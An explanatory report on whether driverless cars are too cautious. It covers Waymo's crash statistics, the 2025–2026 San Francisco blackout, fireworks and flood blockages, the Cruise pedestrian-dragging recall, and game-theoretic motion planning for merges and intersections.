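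None of these datasets separates unnecessary braking from necessary braking. Crash reports cover only braking that ended in a crash, so nobody can use them to calculate how often unnecessary braking causes one. Calculating that rate would require a log of every hard stop by both automated and human-driven cars, including the cause and the distance to the car behind. Operators could get most of this data for their own fleets from the cars' sensors, but human drivers keep no such log.

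### Who writes the reports, and who pays

The operator writes the description of each crash in the federal database. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one. The language model recognised 7 of these from the descriptions alone, although it was told to ignore fault and consider only who hit whom. Jang therefore based the rear-end results on the recorded points of contact. A description of why a car braked would be harder to check, because the points of contact don't show the reason.

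Some induced crashes are missing from the rates. Under the federal rules in force until mid-2025, an operator had to report a crash that its vehicle allegedly contributed to, even if nothing touched the vehicle. Waymo leaves these crashes out of its comparison because police records do not count untouched vehicles either. This treats both sides equally, but it excludes crashes in which a driver swerves into a cyclist or the second and third cars in a queue collide.

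Insurance claims leave out even more of the induced risk. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. These are liability claims, which people make against whoever they hold responsible for a crash. In a rear-end crash, that is usually the driver behind, so a robotaxi that braked for plastic bags could cause such crashes and still have few claims made against it.

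### The crash record as a whole

Waymo's cautious robotaxis have a much better overall crash record than human drivers. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that caution backfires on the road. Waymo reports the following rates per million miles up to June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
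| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These totals include crashes in which someone ran into a stopped Waymo car. In absolute terms, Waymo's cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts. The total would still be far better even if needless braking had caused all 88 of their front-to-rear injury crashes. Crashes that never touched a Waymo car could cancel the benefit only if there had been 841 of them, more than four for every injury crash that did involve one. Some may well have happened, but hardly that many. (Harm from cars that stall in the road or block an ambulance seldom appears as a collision, so these figures say little about it.)

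The Insurance Institute's study independently reaches a similar result, with 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer injury crashes, but it also relies on mileage that Waymo supplied. Neither result applies to other operators. Teoh and colleagues judged Cruise's driverless cars to be likely main contributors in 22% of their more serious crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo's, but they could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise without its mileage.

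Several researchers remain unconvinced. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, who objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less. The benchmarks partly address this by excluding freeways, but they do not match speed limits street by street. Liu also doubts that it makes sense to pool results from different software versions. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University agrees and suggests that companies restart their mileage count after each major update.

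Koopman also objects that robotaxis drive about half their miles empty, so they carry fewer people who could get hurt. Empty cars do inflate the injury results, and Jang calculates that they explain about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. But they cannot explain the airbag results, which show the same 82% reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

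Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a better or worse fatality rate than human drivers. At 127 million miles, the cars had been in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that this rate is worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. But with only two crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around two billion miles.

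The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A robotaxi has none of these problems, so it could brake needlessly every day and still have fewer crashes than the average driver. To find out whether its safety margin is too large, researchers would have to compare it with the same robotaxi using a smaller margin.

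## Driverless taxis that stop and block the road

A robotaxi that cannot work out how to continue has no driver to take over, so it can stop or ask a remote human for advice. Both responses are cautious and usually work. But Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, after a fireworks show in July 2026 and in a flood in November 2026. Excessive caution only partly explains these blockages.

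### Fallback stops and remote assistance

A fallback stop is the stopped state an automated vehicle enters when it cannot continue. Engineering standards call it a minimal risk condition, which suggests a safe place such as the kerb. Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the main standard on driving automation should set minimum requirements for this condition. In Smith's view, a car that pulls over or keeps moving safely while it waits for help is at level 4 of that standard, meaning it needs no human to take over. A car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably only at level 3, which relies on a human as backup.

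Remote assistants are staff who answer a driverless car's questions without steering it. Waymo described its system in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of assistants. An assistant with the right training looks at the scene and gives advice, such as a path around an obstacle, which the car's software accepts or rejects. An answer takes seconds on average, and the car usually resolves the question itself before one arrives. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars.

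This arrangement assumes that a short wait does no harm because a stopped car is safe, and that requests are rare and independent. If 1,000 cars each request help once an hour at random times, and each answer takes 30 seconds, about eight agents are busy on average, and a staff of 20 would almost always be enough. But if all 1,000 cars request help within the same few minutes, those 20 agents need 25 minutes to answer them.

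These figures are invented because the real ones are not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the area. Fortune (2025) reported that by Sunday morning the utility, PG&E, had reconnected 110,000 customers and 21,000 were still without electricity.

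Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns crossing. Human drivers are supposed to do the same. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car first asked a remote assistant to confirm that it should go.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators, Waymo (2026) explained how this went wrong. Some signals were dark from noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo had programmed the cars to wait for an answer, so some stood at the intersections until one came. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or recall them to their depots. It resumed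 service the next day, except where the power was still out.

Early on, several experts told Axios that the blackout had probably cut the cellular link between the cars and the remote staff (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), but Waymo mentions only the backlog in its account. The two explanations call for different remedies, since extra staff cannot help a car that has lost its connection. Waymo states in its letter that such a car can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. If so, a car with no connection might have obstructed traffic less than one still connected and waiting for a reply.

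Waymo at first refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, it disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, or about two per car. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

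The count of 1,593 stops overstates the effect of the dark signals. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic or erratic drivers, and that nobody can be sure the cars needed help in every case. The count also omits how long the stalled cars blocked traffic, which is the most useful fact, and Waymo's representatives declined to provide it at a city hearing in March 2026.

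*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency believes the true numbers were much higher, because its staff were too busy to write reports.

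Caution played a part. The Voice of San Francisco reported that at the March hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain attributed the trouble partly to the "system's cautious approach to intersections with fully dark traffic signals". Waymo has written that it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars did not appear to have suffered a software failure, and blamed an "operational management failure". The two diagnoses are compatible, because the cars followed a cautious rule and the company kept hundreds of them in an area where that rule would overload its staff.

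Waymo has since changed the rule. An alert now warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Jain said at the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

By removing the check, Waymo implied that it added little safety once a car had information about why the signal was dark. If that is right, the check was overly conservative during the blackout. Waymo has not published a comparison of crossings with and without the check, so outsiders cannot confirm this. There is also some evidence that remote checks are unreliable. The report from Markey's office cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave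 it incorrect information.

### How a backlog builds up

A simple queue shows how a fleet can go from no delay to long delays with only a small change in behaviour. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose that a fleet's cars reach dark signals 200 times a minute, and that the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If r is the number of requests per minute and c the number of answers, a backlog grows whenever r is larger than c. After t minutes, the wait facing a new request is

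wait = (r/c − 1) × t

| Share of encounters in which the car asks | Requests per minute | Backlog after 10 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | None | None |
| 15% | 30 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 25% | 50 | 300 | 15 minutes |

The threshold is 10%, where requests arrive as fast as the staff can answer them. At 5% the staff have time to spare, but at 15% they fall behind by 10 requests every minute, and after 10 minutes 100 cars are stopped at intersections.

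How often a car asks for help depends on how sure it must be before it crosses on its own, a safety margin the designer chooses. On an ordinary day, a wide margin causes almost no delay, because few traffic signals are out and an agent answers within seconds. Serious delays occur only when many cars need the same help at once, so a company could run the service for years without noticing that the margin is too wide.

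The real encounter rate was lower than in the example. If Waymo's 7,000 crossings all fell between noon and 11 pm, they averaged about ten a minute, though the peak was presumably higher. The lower rate does not affect the waits, which depend only on the ratio of requests to answers. Ten encounters a minute would produce the same waits if staff could answer one request a minute.

The example is too simple in other ways. A car waiting at one signal does not reach the next, so requests slow down as more of the fleet stops, and the backlog can never exceed the number of cars. But stopped cars also get in the way of others, which may then need help too.

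A backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. If the asking rate in the example falls from 15% back to 5% after 10 minutes, the staff clear the 100 waiting requests at a net rate of 10 a minute, which takes another 10 minutes. If the surge lasts 55 minutes, as long as Waymo took to suspend its service, clearing the backlog takes another 55 minutes. San Francisco received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. A slow recovery would explain this, but so would Waymo's decision to let passengers finish their trips, since those cars still had to cross dark signals.

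The company could hire more agents, take cars off the road sooner or have the cars request checks less often. Doubling the staff in the example would raise the threshold to 20%, but most of the extra agents would be idle on a normal day. Reducing the request rate from 15% to 5% removes the backlog without new staff, provided the cars can cross safely without the check. The company could also set a time limit on each request, after which the car would cross under the four-way-stop rule or, if its confidence is still low, pull over.

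### Robotaxis that block one another

The queue handles each request separately, although many of the stalled cars were blocking one another. Mission Local (2025) described groups of two to five Waymo cars stalled at corners across the city, often in a line, while human drivers went past. Smith found it striking that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and argued that freeing them might require moving particular cars first. Smith wrote that this may be difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

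Suppose five robotaxis are lined up at a traffic light that has gone dark. Each asks for confirmation only when it reaches the front, and each answer takes five minutes. The first car leaves after five minutes and the last after 25. If all five ask at once, the third car may get its answer while the first two still block its way. Either way, agents have to handle five requests about the same broken light.

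A single message that the signal is dark would let all five cars cross in turn. Each car would still need to check for cross traffic, but it could do that with its own sensors, without an agent. Waymo's new regional marking works similarly, giving every car in the area a fact that each previously checked alone.

Sharing information is not enough if the cars are blocking each other. Three robotaxis on neighbouring streets could deadlock, each waiting for the next to clear its exit. An agent who can see only one car's request cannot tell which car should reverse, so a person or program has to look at all three together and choose the order in which they move.

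Smith wrote the analysis within days of the blackout and labelled parts of it as speculation, including the suggestion that Waymo managed its queue of requests badly. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had since created a system for deciding which problems to deal with first. This suggests the earlier system needed improvement, but Waymo has not described either one in enough detail for outsiders to judge.

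Driverless taxis were still blocking roads in the summer of 2026. Sam Gebler, president of the city's firefighters' union, said that robotaxis sometimes travel in a long line, and that when the first one is stuck "the rest turn into paperweights" (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*, 2026).

### Ambulances and fire engines

San Francisco's fire department recorded three incidents during the blackout in which Waymo cars interfered with its work. The city's filing gives the times.

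- At 2:20 pm, the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to make room for the engines that followed.
- Dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near 7th Street at 5:14 pm, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 pm, firefighters set out for a building fire near Grant Avenue. The first crew got through in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another. At 5:53 pm a dispatcher was still on hold with the company.

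The backlog cannot explain the incident at the substation, which happened more than two hours before requests surged. The other two incidents fit the timing of the backlog, but it is unclear from the filing whether those cars were waiting for an answer or had broken down. According to the filing, the city's records cannot separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the outage.

Emergency crews depended on Waymo's telephone hotline for first responders, which became a second queue because the event that stalled the cars had also overwhelmed the hotline's staff. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, contrasted waits this long with the 30 seconds that a new state law requires.

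A smaller version of this had happened in the city on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo's good crash record does not include delays to emergency crews. Few such cases are known, and human drivers also block ambulances. Without a count of how often each does so, we can't tell whether robotaxis delay emergency crews more than other cars do on an ordinary day. In July 2026 a federal lawmaker proposed standards to prevent robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

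### The July 4 gridlock

*Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that Waymo's cars left some drivers stuck for over three hours on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show. Dozens of Waymo's cars were stranded in the Presidio, a park with few exits beside the Golden Gate Bridge.

Some of the stopped taxis had run out of electricity. Waymo confirmed this but did not say how many, according to *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026). These taxis stopped because the company had either misjudged how long they would be out or failed to bring them back in time, not because they had made a cautious decision.

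Other cars may have stopped out of caution. Many people in the area lost phone service, and Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) that a car without a connection cannot get help. Koopman added that even with a good connection, a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. This resembles the overload in December, but Waymo has said only that extreme congestion disrupted several of its vehicles. Its fix for dark traffic signals would not have helped, because a crowd caused the problem this time.

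At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks that night, and one of them caught fire. These cars were not cautious enough, or did not detect the danger.

Waymo's cars were one of several causes of the gridlock. More people than expected had come by car, and the closure of the Golden Gate Bridge left fewer ways out. Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo's cars for blocking key roads. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, wanted the state to consider banning Waymo's cars during major events, but called them only one part of a "stew of bad things".

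### The November floods

On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded several streets in San Francisco, including two lanes of Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in front of the water, in one of the few lanes that drivers could still use, and held up the traffic behind it. The person who filmed the car said it was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes.

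Refusing to drive into water of unknown depth is sensible, and a more daring car would not necessarily have done better. About 15 minutes later, firefighters had to rescue two people whose cars had become stuck in floodwater elsewhere in the city. The car's mistake on Oak Street was waiting in the lane that others needed. If it could not tell that the water was shallow, it should have turned off or pulled over before reaching it.

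Another Waymo car pulled over each time it met a flooded street. Its passenger reported more than ten stops in an hour and a half, and could no longer reach customer support. The car obstructed others less, but it barely functioned as a taxi. A third Waymo car was disabled at another intersection, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). The entry does not give the cause, so this case is not evidence of excessive caution.

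Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm, and it paused the service at around 11 am, about 40 minutes after the Oak Street video. For the next storm, it agreed to pause the service from Monday 23 November, before the rain began (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

Suspending the service is a fallback stop for the whole fleet, and whether it helps depends largely on timing. Cars that are already in their depots when the streets flood do not block anyone. If the company waits until cars are stuck, it still has to get each one out through the same traffic. Suspending early leaves people without rides, possibly for a storm that turns out to be mild, but this is usually less harmful than blocking a street that an ambulance might need.

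### When the fallback manoeuvre causes the injury

Driverless taxis can avoid causing such blockages by leaving the lane before they stop. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a rule for doing this, and it contributed to a serious injury in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

A human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her as well. The car stopped, then began to pull over with her underneath. The California Department of Motor Vehicles found that the car had travelled about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h) before its final stop. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.

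Cruise explained the second movement in the recall report it filed with federal regulators the following month. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was supposed to clear the lane, so it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and the new software keeps the car stationary after a similar collision.

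This injury happened because the car did not correctly detect what it had hit or where the pedestrian was, not because it was overcautious. A driver who had felt the impact would have got out and looked. The rule had a good purpose, since a car stopped in traffic after a minor bump risks a second crash.

A robotaxi that has stopped at a dark signal or a puddle, and has touched nothing, can usually move to the kerb at little risk, so the crash does not show that robotaxis should always stay where they stop. After a collision, moving is riskier than staying still because someone may be under the car. The car should then stay still until a person or a reliable sensor has confirmed that nobody is there, even if it blocks the lane.

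## Planning that accounts for how others respond

A car waiting to turn left across heavy traffic may never get a long enough gap. A human driver often gets across anyway, because an oncoming driver slows down to make room. A planner that treats oncoming cars as obstacles on fixed courses cannot plan such a turn, because it never predicts that a driver will slow down for it.

Such planners predict first and then plan, like those that freeze in crowds. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) links this approach to excessive caution and, in some cases, unsafe driving. Interaction-aware planning instead predicts how others will respond to each movement the car might make. The interacting Gaussian processes used in the Caltech dining hall were one way to do this. Another is to treat the encounter as a game in which every road user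 has goals and responds to the others.

### Costs, equilibria and leaders

Each agent i in the game has a cost J_i, which depends on its own trajectory π_i and on everyone else's trajectories, π_−i. A trajectory gives an agent's position and speed at every moment. The cost adds up over time:

J_i(π_i, π_−i) = sum over time of c_i(π_i(t), π_−i(t))

In the driving experiments in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025), the cost c_i is one unit per second of travel plus a penalty that grows as the nearest other vehicle gets closer. A vehicle therefore keeps its cost low by arriving soon and staying clear of others.

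In a Nash equilibrium π*, each trajectory is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing alone:

J_i(π*_i, π*_−i) ≤ J_i(π_i, π*_−i), for every agent i and every trajectory π_i it could take

A Stackelberg solution puts the agents in order. A leader commits to a trajectory first, and the followers then make their best responses. The leader can work out those responses in advance, so it chooses the π₁ that minimises

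J₁(π₁, best response to π₁)

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* that it is clear who leads at a four-way stop, where whoever arrives first goes first, but unclear in many other encounters.

### A merge as a two-by-two game

Suppose an automated car on a slip road is level with a driver on the main road. The car can merge ahead of the driver or wait and merge behind. The driver can slow down to yield or keep the same speed. The figures below are invented and are in seconds of delay, with a collision counted as 10,000 seconds.

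| | Driver yields | Driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges ahead | Car 0, driver 2 | Both 10,000 |
| Car waits | Car 5, driver 2 | Car 4, driver 0 |

A two-stage planner predicts that the driver will keep the same speed, so the car waits. If the next driver is close behind, the planner makes the same prediction and the car waits again. In dense traffic, the car can reach the end of the slip road without merging.

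The game has two Nash equilibria. Either the car merges and the driver yields, or the car waits and the driver keeps speed. As in the game of chicken, neither side can gain by changing its action alone, so the costs do not determine which equilibrium will occur.

A Stackelberg solution determines the outcome by naming a leader. If the car leads, it merges, because the driver's best response to merging is to yield (cost 0), while the best response to waiting is to keep speed (cost 4). If the driver leads, the driver keeps speed and the car waits. A designer who makes the car the leader has therefore assumed that the driver will yield.

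Some merges have only one equilibrium. If the gap is long enough for the car to merge without affecting anyone, merging is best whatever the other driver does, and a two-stage planner will also choose to merge. An action that is best whatever others do is called a dominant strategy. In their survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, Lin and Tian (2025) note that such strategies are rare in realistic traffic.

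### Influencing the other driver

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) made the car the leader. They first used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that would explain a person's driving. The planner then solves a nested optimisation. For each trajectory the car could take, it calculates the response that would earn the human driver the most reward, and it chooses the trajectory that is best for the car given that response.

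In a poster, Sadigh and colleagues compare their interaction-aware planner with one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle. The obstacle-avoiding car merges behind the driver, while the interaction-aware car merges ahead because its model predicts that the driver will brake.

Other manoeuvres emerged without anyone programming them as signals. The car blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get a driver to go first. Backing up could also end a standoff between two waiting cars. A user study suggested that the car could influence people's actions as intended.

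Merging ahead of someone to slow them down may also be aggressive, in that it forces them to react to avoid harm. Fisac and colleagues point out that game-theoretic planning need not make a car aggressive, because the car's behaviour depends on the objective its designer chooses, and that objective can include the comfort and safety of others. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later account of the research, describes the aim as influencing people towards safer outcomes.

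The nested optimisation is also slow. In the simulated driving scenarios of *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), planning with a model of the human's response took roughly four times as long as planning with a naive prediction. The paper proposes switching between simple and elaborate models of the human during the drive.

### Looking several seconds ahead

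The 2016 method assumes that the driver knows the car's planned trajectory and adapts to it completely. Fisac and colleagues object that a driver could know another car's plan only a very short time ahead. In their game, the driver responds at each step to what the car is doing at that moment, and the car can respond at the next step.

Solving this game with realistic vehicle dynamics would take too long, so the planner has two parts. A strategic planner looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps. It reduces the two vehicles to three or four numbers, such as the distance between them and their relative speed, and computes the value of every state by working backwards from the end of the five seconds. A tactical planner then works out detailed steering and acceleration for the next half-second, adding the strategic value of the state the car would end up in. The car can therefore choose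 a slightly worse half-second if it leads to a better position.

Fisac and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated two-lane highway with one simulated human driver.

| Manoeuvre | Tactical planner alone | Both planners |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, starting ahead of the driver | Merges slowly | Merges quickly |
| Merge, starting behind the driver | Overtakes but does not merge | Overtakes and merges |
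| Overtake from the same lane | Stays behind | Overtakes and returns to the lane |

Fisac and colleagues then checked whether looking further ahead explained the difference. They gave the tactical planner a horizon of two seconds, but the car still failed to overtake. When the simulated driver held a slow, constant speed, the car braked abruptly to avoid a collision, because at every step its model predicted that the driver was about to accelerate as hard as possible. They blame the model's assumption that the driver knows the car's plan.

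Fisac and colleagues counted any overtaking manoeuvre that ended in front of the driver as a success, which is generous. The most detailed version of their planner first brought the car up behind the driver to pressure them to change lanes, and overtook on the right only if the driver stayed put. The researchers call this "tailgating". They had also given the car a slightly higher target speed and a preference for being ahead of the human, a questionable goal that the planner pursued effectively.

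The method covers one other driver, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

### Estimating how selfish a driver is

A planner can make a better guess about which equilibrium a driver will choose if it knows how much the driver cares about others. Schwarting and colleagues express this as an angle φ, called social value orientation. A driver's utility is

cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

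A selfish driver has φ = 0° and ignores the other's reward. A prosocial driver has φ = 45° and weighs both rewards equally. An altruistic driver has φ = 90°. A competitive driver has φ = −45° and gains from the other's loss.

In the merge above, the driver loses 2 seconds by yielding and the car loses 4 by waiting. The driver prefers to let the car in when 2 cos(φ) < 4 sin(φ), or when φ is above about 27°. A prosocial driver would therefore rather yield, and a selfish one would not. According to research that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% individualistic, so a planner that assumes drivers are purely selfish will often be wrong.

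Drivers can't report their angle, so the planner infers it. It predicts a trajectory for each possible angle and favours the angles whose trajectories match what the driver does. It then uses the estimated angles to solve for a Nash equilibrium among all the vehicles.

The researchers tested the predictions on recordings of 92 merges on US Highway 101. Compared with a baseline that treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes, modeling the merge as a game between selfish drivers reduced the squared error in predicted position by only 5%. Adding the angle that best fitted each merge reduced the error by 18%, and re-estimating the angle throughout the merge reduced it by 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the angle differ between drivers and change during a merge.

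The estimated angle can change within seconds, so it is a poor guide to a driver's character. In one recorded merge, a driver at first left too little room and the method labelled the driver selfish. Three seconds later the driver dropped back and the label changed to prosocial, then returned to selfish when the driver closed the gap. In a simulated merge, the estimate was inaccurate until the two cars began to affect each other, and it drifted away from the true value afterwards. The estimate is therefore least reliable as a car approaches a merge, when planning ahead would be most useful.

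Recorded drivers also can't react to an automated car that wasn't there. Schwarting and colleagues tested their car's own decisions only in simulation. In one run, the car waited at a left turn while two selfish drivers passed, then turned when a third, altruistic driver slowed down.

### Games with many road users

Most road encounters involve more than two agents, and a common way to plan for them is iterative best response. The solver starts with a guess at every agent's trajectory, then improves one agent's trajectory at a time while holding the others fixed. It keeps cycling through the agents until no trajectory changes much. If the process converges, the result is approximately an equilibrium.

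The equilibrium a solver finds can depend on its starting guess. In the merge, if the first guess is that the driver keeps speed, the car's best response is to wait. The driver's best response to that is to keep speed, so the solver stops there. If the first guess is that the driver yields, the solver stops at the equilibrium in which the car merges. Both answers are valid, but the solver's output doesn't show that the other one exists.

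Leaving out road users who barely matter saves time. In *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025) use a graph of who affects whom to choose the few road users to include in the game the car plans with. They report less needless waiting and yielding than with the popular method of playing a separate game against each road user. A car that plays separate games can miss, for instance, that an oncoming driver has to stop for a pedestrian anyway, which gives the car time to turn. Their case study was a simulated intersection.

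*Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* (Panahandeh, Pirani and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the game by giving each road user a handful of possible next positions and scoring every combination. The score penalizes distance from the intended path, closeness to others and, for people without a set path, distance from their goal. The planner checks whether each combination is a Nash equilibrium, moves everyone one step and repeats the process. A separate rule sets the car's speed by comparing when the car and the nearest road user would reach the point where their paths cross.

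One study compared three planners in ten simulated runs of a left turn involving a pedestrian and a human-driven car. The encounter lasts about five seconds.

| Planner | Average computing time |
|---|---|
| One-step search | 1.01 s |
| Iterative best response over several steps | 46 s |
| Iterative linear-quadratic solver | 178 s |

The linear-quadratic solver repeatedly solves a simpler approximation of the game. In one run it produced a path that the car could not follow. With two more pedestrians, the one-step search took three seconds, which was still shorter than the encounter. The developers of the fastest method reported these timings and also tuned the other two methods, so the ranking isn't neutral.

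The planner has also run on a real vehicle, the University of Waterloo's WATonoBus, a shuttle with a top speed of 20 km/h. As the shuttle approached a bus stop on a rainy day, a parked car pulled out in front of it. The planner steered the shuttle left around the car and back to its path.

This test shows that the method can run in real time, but it provides little evidence about safety or caution. It covered a single encounter, and it didn't measure delay or compare the method with another planner. The shuttle's sensors also placed the centre of the other car near its rear at one moment and near its front left corner at another, which matters when the game's cost functions depend on distances. Some games lack the kind of equilibrium the planner searches for, a problem Panahandeh and colleagues leave to future work.

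### Searching for a chosen equilibrium

Engle and colleagues address the problem of several equilibria with game-theoretic nested search, which looks for the equilibrium that scores best on an overall objective, such as the sum of everyone's costs. An outer search extends the joint trajectories of all the vehicles one second at a time, starting with the most promising. After each extension, an inner search checks whether any one vehicle could reach the same place in the same time at lower cost while the others' trajectories stay fixed. If so, the joint trajectory is not an equilibrium, and the outer search discards it along with all its possible extensions.

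Discarding it this early loses nothing, because if a vehicle could improve the first part of its trajectory and still arrive at the same place and time, it could improve the whole trajectory. Engle and colleagues use this to prove that the search finds the best equilibrium among the movements it considers. However, the inner search does not check whether a vehicle would do better to end up somewhere else, so its test is weaker than the definition of an equilibrium requires.

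The method found four equilibria for one simulated merge, in which a vehicle had to cross a second vehicle's lane to reach a third vehicle's lane. As the researchers lowered the merging vehicle's priority and raised the penalty for closeness, the solution changed from an aggressive merge to an ordinary one, then to yielding before merging, and finally to a manoeuvre they label "over-cautious". An equilibrium can therefore be too cautious. It guarantees only that no agent can gain by changing its plan alone, so all of them might still do better by changing their plans together.

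Engle and colleagues also warn against Stackelberg planning because it gives the leader an unfair advantage. They write that in driving it can make one vehicle overly aggressive and the rest overly conservative. In the merge example, the leader always goes first, which delays the follower every time.

The search usually took less than five seconds for two vehicles, but some problems with three took several minutes. Those times exclude building the map of possible movements, which took several hours for one scenario. The planner also solves the game once and then carries out the whole solution, so it cannot adapt if a vehicle departs from it.

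### When cars choose different equilibria

A planner can find the best equilibrium and still fail, because the other driver may be following a different one. The two cars can then collide or deadlock, as at the one-lane bridge.

Engle and colleagues simulated such mismatches, and most ended in collisions. Almost every scenario still ended in a collision even when each vehicle could observe the others and replan at every step. This second test was harsh because each vehicle chose the equilibrium that was best for itself, which relied on the others accommodating it. But self-interested planners from rival companies might do something similar.

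Right of way helps because everyone can use it to choose the same equilibrium. Engle and colleagues suggest that an outside authority could set the overall objective for the same purpose. Such an authority could coordinate automated cars, but it could not make human drivers notice them.

Simulations avoid the mismatch when the same planner controls every car. In *Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation*, Nour, Sarkar and Zaki (2026) simulated a 7 km stretch of Dublin's M50 motorway with one lane closed for 1 km. Their planner pairs each car that has to leave the closed lane with the nearest car behind it in the next lane. It samples six-second trajectories for both cars and scores every combination, with weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for avoiding sudden braking and 0.2 for progress. Both cars then follow a Nash equilibrium for two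 seconds before the planner solves the game again.

The study compared the planner with standard lane-changing models over ten matched half-hour runs in heavy traffic. A conflict is a near miss between cars in adjacent lanes.

| Simulated cars | Measure | Standard model | Game planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly automated | Conflicts per minute | 525.5 | 342.9 |
| Partly automated | Share of readings under 2 s from a collision | 28% | 6% |
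| Fully automated | Conflicts per minute | 288.4 | 286.1 |
| Fully automated | Share of readings under 2 s from a collision | 2.8% | 0.3% |

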